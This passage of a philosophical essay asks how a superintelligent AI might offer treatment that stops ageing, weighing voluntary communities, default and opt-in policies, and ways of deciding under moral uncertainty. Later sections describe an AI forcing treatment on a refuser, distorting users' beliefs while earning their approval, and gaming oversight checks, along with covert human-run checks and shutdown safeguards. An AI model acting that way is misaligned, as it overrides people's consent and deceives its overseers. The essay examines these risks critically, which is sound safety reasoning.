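Ordinary illness is an easier case. Courts already order blood transfusions for children whose parents refuse them on religious grounds, because a child who dies never gets to make their own choices. A community that chose to stay mortal could keep its children mortal until they were old enough to decide for themselves, but it could not refuse them treatment for leukaemia.

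### Places where people still grow old

To fulfil his more reasonable wish, to grow old among people who are also growing old, Paul needs a community. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick listed people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and doubted that one kind of society could be best for all of them. He proposed a framework in which people form whatever communities they like and nobody has to stay in one. A community may have strict rules that would be wrong for a whole country, because its members chose them and can leave.

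A town of people who had refused the treatment could preserve a good deal. Ines would have friends with white hair. The orchestra would need young players because the old ones retired, and schoolchildren would know people near the end of their lives. If the town also refused the AI's labour, people would have to bake bread and mend roofs, and a good baker would matter to her neighbours.

A town of volunteers couldn't give Paul a world in which everyone is mortal. It also couldn't make death unavoidable, because every member would know that she could leave and live on. Some people love finitude partly because they don't have to choose it, and to them the town might seem like a reenactment. The only way to give them what they want is to take the treatment away from everybody else or make people forget that it exists, and either would do far too much harm.

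People also have to be able to use their right to leave in practice. A woman of 70 who leaves the town might lose her home, her friends and her choir. Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that girls in some traditional communities are much less able to leave than boys, because they get less education and marry younger. Nozick admitted that children are a difficulty, and that someone would have to make sure they learned about other ways of living, even against their parents' wishes. An AI could provide a place to go, money for the move and a treatment that still worked at 70, but it couldn't provide the friends. If too many people left, those who stayed would lose the town they had joined, but they would have no right to stop the others from leaving.

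Hardship raises a further problem, because help would never be far away. Thoreau's cabin was less than two miles from his family's house, and he often went home for dinner. Hoeing his beans was tiring work, but he wouldn't have starved if they had failed. People in a farming town with a superintelligence nearby would be in the same position. They would still have the effort, the skill and most of the pleasure of a good harvest. But they would know they could survive a bad one, so neighbours would lose some of what they mean to one another when they help.

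The town could recover part of this by agreeing that anyone who accepts the AI's help must move away for a year. Residents would then have a reason to turn to each other first. But the rule would be hardest on whoever needed help most, and a man with a broken hip might lie in pain because he didn't want to lose his home. A gentler rule could apply to accepting food and money from the AI, but not medicine.

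The Amish already live roughly this way. They are a short drive from supermarkets and welfare offices, but they reject public welfare. Congress has exempted them from social security taxes because they support one another. When a barn burns down, the neighbours rebuild it, and their help matters because the family won't ask the state for any. But most Amish parents take a seriously ill child to a hospital.

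## Making the offer and checking that it works

A town for people who want to grow old would suit Ines and partly satisfy Paul, but most people wouldn't move there, and many haven't decided what they want. The AI needs a policy for them too, and a way to find out if that policy isn't working.

### A thousand people and four policies

Suppose 1,000 people answer as Americans did when researchers asked about a pill for living forever: 330 would accept the treatment, 420 would refuse it and 250 are unsure. Suppose half of the unsure people would accept if they thought about it properly, and nobody else would change their mind. On reflection, then, 455 people would want to stop ageing and 545 would not.

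| Policy | People the AI treats | Those who would have declined on reflection | People who age but would have accepted on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory removal | 1,000 | 545 | 0 |
| Removal by default with a right to exit | 580 | 125 | 0 |
| Offer on request | 330 | 0 | 125 |
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 455 |

Compulsory removal is wrong for more than half of these people, and no removal lets 455 people die who would have wanted to live. The default and the offer make 125 mistakes each, all among people who never decided, so which is better depends on how bad each mistake is. A woman whom the AI treats by default can stop when she realises she doesn't want the treatment, and will then grow old a few years later than she otherwise would have, whereas a woman who would have accepted treatment but never got round to asking for it will die. If that death is ten times as bad as an unwanted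 treatment that can be stopped, the default does less harm as long as more than one in eleven of the people who never decided would have accepted.

The option to stop is valuable even to people who never use it. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) explains that new information is worth having only if it might change what someone does. Suppose a person doesn't know whether a long life would suit her and can find out only by trying. It would be worth 10 to her if it suits her and −6 if it doesn't, and the chances are even. If she can't stop, the treatment is worth 2 to her on average. If she can stop, and trying it and then stopping is worth −1, the average rises to 4.5 because she can act on what she learns. If only half of the people who wanted to stop managed to do it, that gain of 2.5 would be halved.

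The case for treating unsure people by default therefore depends on the treatment being easy to stop. If it were permanent, an unwanted treatment might be as bad as an unwanted death, and the default would then be better only if more than half of the unsure would have accepted treatment.

Another drawback of the default is that the AI would be changing people's bodies without their agreement. Doctors don't normally treat competent adults who have said nothing, even when the treatment is safe. The AI can avoid most of this problem by asking everyone directly, so that nobody stops ageing, or goes on ageing, just because they said nothing.

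Hospitals face a small version of this choice when they offer HIV tests. In the trial reported in *Cash incentives versus defaults for HIV testing*, emergency department staff told patients that a rapid test was available. They then said that patients could let someone know if they wanted it, asked "Would you like a test today?", or said "You will be tested unless you decline." The second approach, which researchers call active choice, is the one an AI could use with everybody.

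Opt-out defaults don't always increase uptake. *A Comparison of Patient Satisfaction* reports on an emergency department that used opt-in and opt-out testing in separate phases. In the opt-in phase, staff offered the test to 28 per cent of potentially eligible patients, and 63 per cent of those accepted. In the opt-out phase, staff approached 76 per cent, but only 31 per cent of those accepted, and a quarter of those who accepted never had the test. The share of patients who completed a test was almost identical, at 17.4 and 17.5 per cent. Staff approached far more people in the opt-out phase, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, but it does suggest that not objecting is a weaker form of consent than asking.

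People also opt out when it is easy. At a Singapore hospital that made HIV testing the default, 79 per cent of 41,543 eligible patients opted out over two years, according to *Opt-out of Voluntary HIV Testing*. But some refusals rest on mistakes. *The Prevalence of Undiagnosed HIV Infection in Those Who Decline HIV Screening* describes a hospital where about 44 per cent of eligible patients declined a default test, mainly because they didn't think they were at risk. The researchers suspected that many were underestimating their risk. An AI could ask people why they were refusing and correct errors like this before accepting their answer.

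Some of the 250 will still be unsure after the AI first asks, so it can ask them again. Of the 125 who would eventually accept, fewer than one on average would die within a year if they were all 61, but about 31 would if they were all 95. The AI can therefore wait much longer before asking a hesitant 61-year-old again, though if the treatment stops ageing without reversing it, she will keep any ageing that happens in the meantime.

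Asking again would also help if opinion shifts. A contributor to Lifeboat Foundation's *New study finds most adults would not take a life extension pill* (2021) predicted that people would "change their tune" once they saw a real treatment work safely. If that is right, many of the 420 would come back and accept. Asking them again would take little effort even if the prediction is wrong.

### When theories of welfare disagree

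The AI still has to decide how far to go with someone like Ines, who was asked and refused. That depends partly on what is good for her, and theories of welfare disagree about that. The illustrative values in the table below show how much better or worse each policy would be for one person who refuses, compared with no removal. The table omits removal by default because anyone who refuses would still age under it, just as under an offer.

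| | Compulsory removal | Offer | No removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Desire theory | −6 | 2 | 0 |
| Objective-list theory | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| *Total if the AI gives them 25, 45 and 30 per cent* | −0.9 | 2.55 | 0 |
| *Total if the AI gives them 80, 10 and 10 per cent* | 4.3 | 2.9 | 0 |

Under hedonism, compulsory treatment is best because it guarantees her many more pleasant years. Offering it is worth half as much because she may never accept. Under desire theory, forcing the treatment on her frustrates a wish about her whole life, while offering it does some good because she may come to want it. Under an objective list theory, the friendships and achievements of a longer life barely make up for the autonomy she would lose by being forced, so the offer is better.

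MacAskill and his co-authors recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying each theory's score by one's *credence* in it (how likely one thinks it is to be true) and choosing the option with the highest total. An AI with a credence of 0.25 in hedonism and 0.45 and 0.30 in the other two theories would make the offer and respect the refusal. If its credences were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it would treat her by force. If the credences in the other two theories stay in their original 3:2 ratio, force has the highest total once the AI's credence in hedonism exceeds about 65 per cent.

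That should worry a designer, because an AI could become 65 per cent confident in something false. A confident AI would even gain more from checking. Learning for certain which theory was true would improve the choice of the AI with mixed credences by 0.75 units on average, and that of the confident hedonist by 1.0, because the hedonist would do so much harm if it were wrong. Real evidence about ethics is never certain, and MacAskill and colleagues show that its value falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. In one of their examples, a charity should pay up to $3.7 million for perfect moral information about where to spend $10 million, $2.3 million if the information is 90 per cent reliable, and nothing if it is only 70 per cent reliable, because it would then give the money to the same cause whatever it heard.

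The totals may not mean anything. Under a given theory, one difference can be twice as large as another, but the theory doesn't fix the size of the unit, just as the facts about temperature don't settle whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we multiplied all the hedonist scores by ten, hedonism would still rank everything in the same order and by the same proportions, but an AI with mixed credences would prefer compulsory treatment, by 12.6 to 9.3. In this example, any multiplier above 5.6 has that effect.

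MacAskill's team argues that people compare scores from different theories all the time, and thinks philosophers who call this impossible go too far. For example, we understand someone who says she used to think stealing from big companies was slightly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. Comparison is easiest when two views differ on only one point. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist who puts pleasure on the list might agree about how bad a toothache is, and we could use the toothache to set a common unit.

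Even then, there may be more than one reasonable way to do it. Someone who comes to believe that animals matter as much as people might decide that animals matter far more than she had supposed, or that people matter far less. Eating chicken is a grave wrong on the first view and hardly matters on the second. Someone converted to hedonism might value pleasure as much as before and think everything else worthless, or might give pleasure all the importance she used to spread over friendship, knowledge and the rest. The second conversion would give an AI a much stronger reason to force treatment on Ines.

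When theories can't be compared, the same authors suggest rescaling them so that each has the same variance, a measure of how widely its scores are spread. Rescaling the table this way gives the AI with mixed credences a total of 1.29 for the offer and 0.06 for compulsion. The confident hedonist would still choose compulsion, by 1.86 to 1.28. Another drawback is that a theory on which the treatment matters enormously would get no more weight than one on which it hardly matters.

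### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) proposed another approach, which he called a metaphor and didn't think was exactly right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it. Each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to one's credence in the theory. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the option with the most votes wins. While they bargain, though, they believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote, so even a large majority has a reason to compromise with a small minority.

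If the AI divides its credence among the three theories, its parliament would have 25 hedonists, 45 desire theorists and 30 objective-list theorists. The hedonists would want to treat Ines by force, and the other 75 would vote for the offer. But the hedonists could bargain for, say, a promise that the AI will ask her again when she is 70. That seems better than ignoring them.

A parliament with 80 hedonists would be worse for Ines. The hedonists would expect 5.4 units from the lottery (an 80 per cent chance of 6 and a 20 per cent chance of 3), so they would reject an offer worth 3. The desire theorists would expect −4.4. They could protect Ines only if the parliament were also deciding other matters. They might then promise the hedonists their votes on, say, how much effort to put into curing depression. But adding decisions would also make the outcome much harder to work out.

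The parliament is better than expected choiceworthiness at limiting the influence of extreme views. Suppose the AI gives a credence of only 0.1 per cent to a view on which even offering people an escape from natural death scores −10,000. The offer's total drops from 2.55 to about −7.5, and the "no removal" option wins. In a parliament of 1,000 delegates, that view would have one.

However, the majority preferences of a parliament can form a cycle. Suppose a third of its delegates rank the policies, from best to worst, as default, offer, no removal; another third rank them offer, no removal, default; and the rest rank them no removal, default, offer. Two-thirds then prefer the default to the offer, two-thirds the offer to no removal, and two-thirds no removal to the default. An AI that compared the policies in pairs would never settle on one. Newberry and Ord call this a major defect, but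 think it is almost unavoidable if extreme views are to be kept from taking over.

A designer could instead put the theories in a strict order. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planning system that allows this, using the example of stealing insulin. If avoiding theft has absolute priority, the system waits, even if stealing would have better consequences. If the theories rank equally, the system chooses partly by considering how each choice would look in hindsight. A strict order could protect Ines's refusal from a confident hedonist, but if desire theory always came first, the AI would have to satisfy someone's faintest wish no matter how much it reduced her happiness.

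None of these methods is good enough for an AI to rely on by itself. The safest approach is probably to forbid compulsory treatment of competent adults outright and let the AI weigh theories of welfare only when choosing how to offer treatment. This would give up some welfare if hedonism is true. But people with very different views could accept it, which matters when the AI's actions affect everyone. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, argue that our uncertainty about morality gives institutions some reason to act in ways they can justify to people who disagree, although the reason isn't always decisive.

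### What the offer should include

The AI should relieve suffering that people haven't chosen before it improves lives that are already going well. MacAskill and colleagues note that some plausible moral views make relieving suffering more important than increasing happiness, others make them equally important, and no reasonable view makes it less important. So someone who is unsure should lean towards relief. But putting relief first makes other people wait. If curing painful diseases delayed the treatment for ageing by a month, about five million people would die in that month at present rates, though many of them would die from those diseases. The AI should therefore put relief first only when it can't do both. MacAskill and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from one such argument alone, and this one wouldn't justify removing Ines's grief without asking her.

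Treatments should be reversible wherever possible. Yudkowsky didn't want humanity to spend eternity wishing the programmers had done something differently, and he thought the first version of an AI's goals should not already include "one-way steps". For ageing, this means preferring a treatment that people have to renew over one that lasts forever, even if the renewable one is less convenient or slightly less effective. Reversing the treatment won't undo everything. If Ines stops treatment at 300, she can grow old, but not alongside the friends who refused it when she accepted.

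People need a right to stop and a right to start again, so that someone who was tired of life at 200 could age for five years and see how she felt. The right to start again also makes refusing less frightening for Ines at 61. But because she can always change her mind, she may have to keep explaining her choice to her family, which is the burden Velleman described. The AI could lighten it by keeping her decision private and raising the subject only as often as she has agreed to.

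Many people would like a long life that ends. *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension* reports that in the American poll from about 2018, 42 per cent wanted to live longer than normal but not forever, more than twice as many as wanted to live forever. In *A few notes on The Culture*, the novelist Iain M. Banks imagines a society run with the help of powerful AIs where most people make that choice. They live for about 350 to 400 years, spend most of that time in bodies like those of people in their mid-twenties, and then age and die. They think of death as "giving shape to life", which is almost how Ines put it. But nothing is compulsory, and some people choose biological immortality or choose to be stored and woken every century or so.

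The AI could let Ines arrange now to start ageing at 300. Someone who wanted an end without a set date could ask it not to reduce their risk of a fatal accident below 0.1 per cent a year, which would give them about a thousand more years on average. But Ines may change her mind. If she can cancel whenever she likes, she hasn't really committed herself, but if she can never cancel, the AI will have to let her die even if she begs to live. It could let her cancel only after she had repeated the request over several months, since ageing is slow enough to allow the wait. This would stop her from abandoning her plan after one bad night, but still let her abandon it if she kept wanting to live. People who wanted an end they could never escape wouldn't get it, but I think that drawback is worth accepting.

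The AI should go slowly with changes that affect everyone. It can reverse Ines's treatment without affecting her neighbours, but it can't easily make a crowded city less crowded, or bring back a profession after nobody has trained for it for fifty years. It could try large changes to work or housing in a few willing towns and wait to see how people get on. Delay hurts the people who would have benefited sooner, so the AI should slow down the shared changes and not the treatment itself. For example, it could limit births or terms of office before making anyone wait to stop ageing.

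Finally, the AI should leave some tasks to people who ask for them. Banks writes that people hate to feel exploited, "but they also hate to feel useless". In his invented society, machines could do all the work, but people supervise some of it, and how much they supervise depends on how many want to. Whoever receives the work bears any loss in quality. That hardly matters if Ines's neighbour bakes slightly worse bread than the AI, but it matters a great deal if he is a surgeon. A patient who knows the odds may still choose him, but nobody should have to accept a worse operation so that a surgeon can feel needed.

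### How failure would show

An AI could follow all these terms and still go wrong in ways people found pleasant. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations between the public and Claude, looking for ones that might leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. The most common severe problem, the risk of seriously distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, and a decision about ageing involves all three. At a rate of one in a thousand, one conversation with each of eight billion people would put eight million at risk.

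Users gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people later regretted sending personal messages that the AI had written for them, and said things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues also tested a model trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. It sometimes gave higher scores to replies that were more likely to disempower people. So a designer couldn't rely on immediate approval to check the AI or to train it.

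One sign of trouble would be that people stop refusing treatment after talking to the AI. Some should change their minds, because some people refuse by mistake. To measure the AI's effect, a designer could randomly assign people either to read a description of the treatment, agreed between supporters and opponents, or to talk to the AI. Suppose 35 per cent of those who read the description still refuse, but only 5 per cent of those who talk to the AI do. The AI may have answered questions that the description left out, but it more likely persuaded people to accept. With 1,000 people in each group, even a gap of about four percentage points would be unlikely to be chance. The same test would detect an AI that was talking people out of treatment. A year later, researchers should ask people, without the AI present, whether they still agree with their decision.

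Another sign would be an exit that nobody uses. If the AI treated the 580 people in the example by default, we would expect up to 125 of them, or about 22 per cent, to want to stop. If only a handful had stopped after twenty years, the others might have come to enjoy being ageless, but they might also not know how to stop, or be afraid to. Volunteers could try to stop treatment, recording how long it took and what anyone said to discourage them. Researchers could also ask people in private whether they wanted to stop, and compare the answers with the number who had stopped.

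Hardship could also persist only among the poor, while everyone else calls it the poor's way of life. Pew Research Center found in 2013 that 46 per cent of black and of Hispanic Americans wanted treatments that would greatly lengthen their lives, compared with 34 per cent of white Americans, while education made no significant difference. If black and Hispanic Americans, or people with little schooling, later turned out to be *less* likely to have the treatment, a difference in what people want would be a poor explanation. The AI should then look for missing clinics, hidden costs or mistrust. It can test whether people value hard work by giving them enough money to stop. A farmer who still harvests by hand probably enjoys it, but if everyone in a village stops work the next morning, they weren't doing it for the sake of the struggle.

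Regret among people who declined is the hardest failure to detect, because many of them will be dead. A survey of living people who declined might find little regret if most of it comes in the last few months of life. The AI would have to ask people as they age and become ill, and count those who request the treatment too late for it to help. It should compare their regret with that of people who accepted, but not treat the two as equal, since people who accepted can still stop. If many who declined say they misunderstood what they were refusing, the AI needs to explain the treatment better. If they understood but are afraid at the end, it should make sure the treatment still works at that stage.

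People's choices when everything is available can also be a warning. Banks suggests that if everyone is free to spend most of their time drugged, and does, their society will know that something is wrong with reality. An AI could watch for similar signs. If half of a rich and healthy town asked to sleep for a century, the AI should find out what made life there so dull before granting the request.

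A superintelligence that knew about these checks could pass all of them without deserving to. For example, it could persuade a few hundred people to stop the treatment so that many people appeared to be using the exit. People should run some of the checks themselves, without telling the AI which towns they have chosen or what they will ask. This wouldn't stop an AI determined to deceive them, but it would help catch one that meant well and had drifted into bad habits.

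If a check fails, switching the AI off might be a bad remedy. Yudkowsky's precautions included a safe shutdown, but if only the AI could renew the treatment, shutting it down would make millions of people start ageing against their will. Before the AI treats anyone, it should teach human doctors to give and stop the treatment without its help. Then people could turn off an AI that had become too persuasive, and Ines could ask her own doctor at 89 whether it was too late to change her mind.
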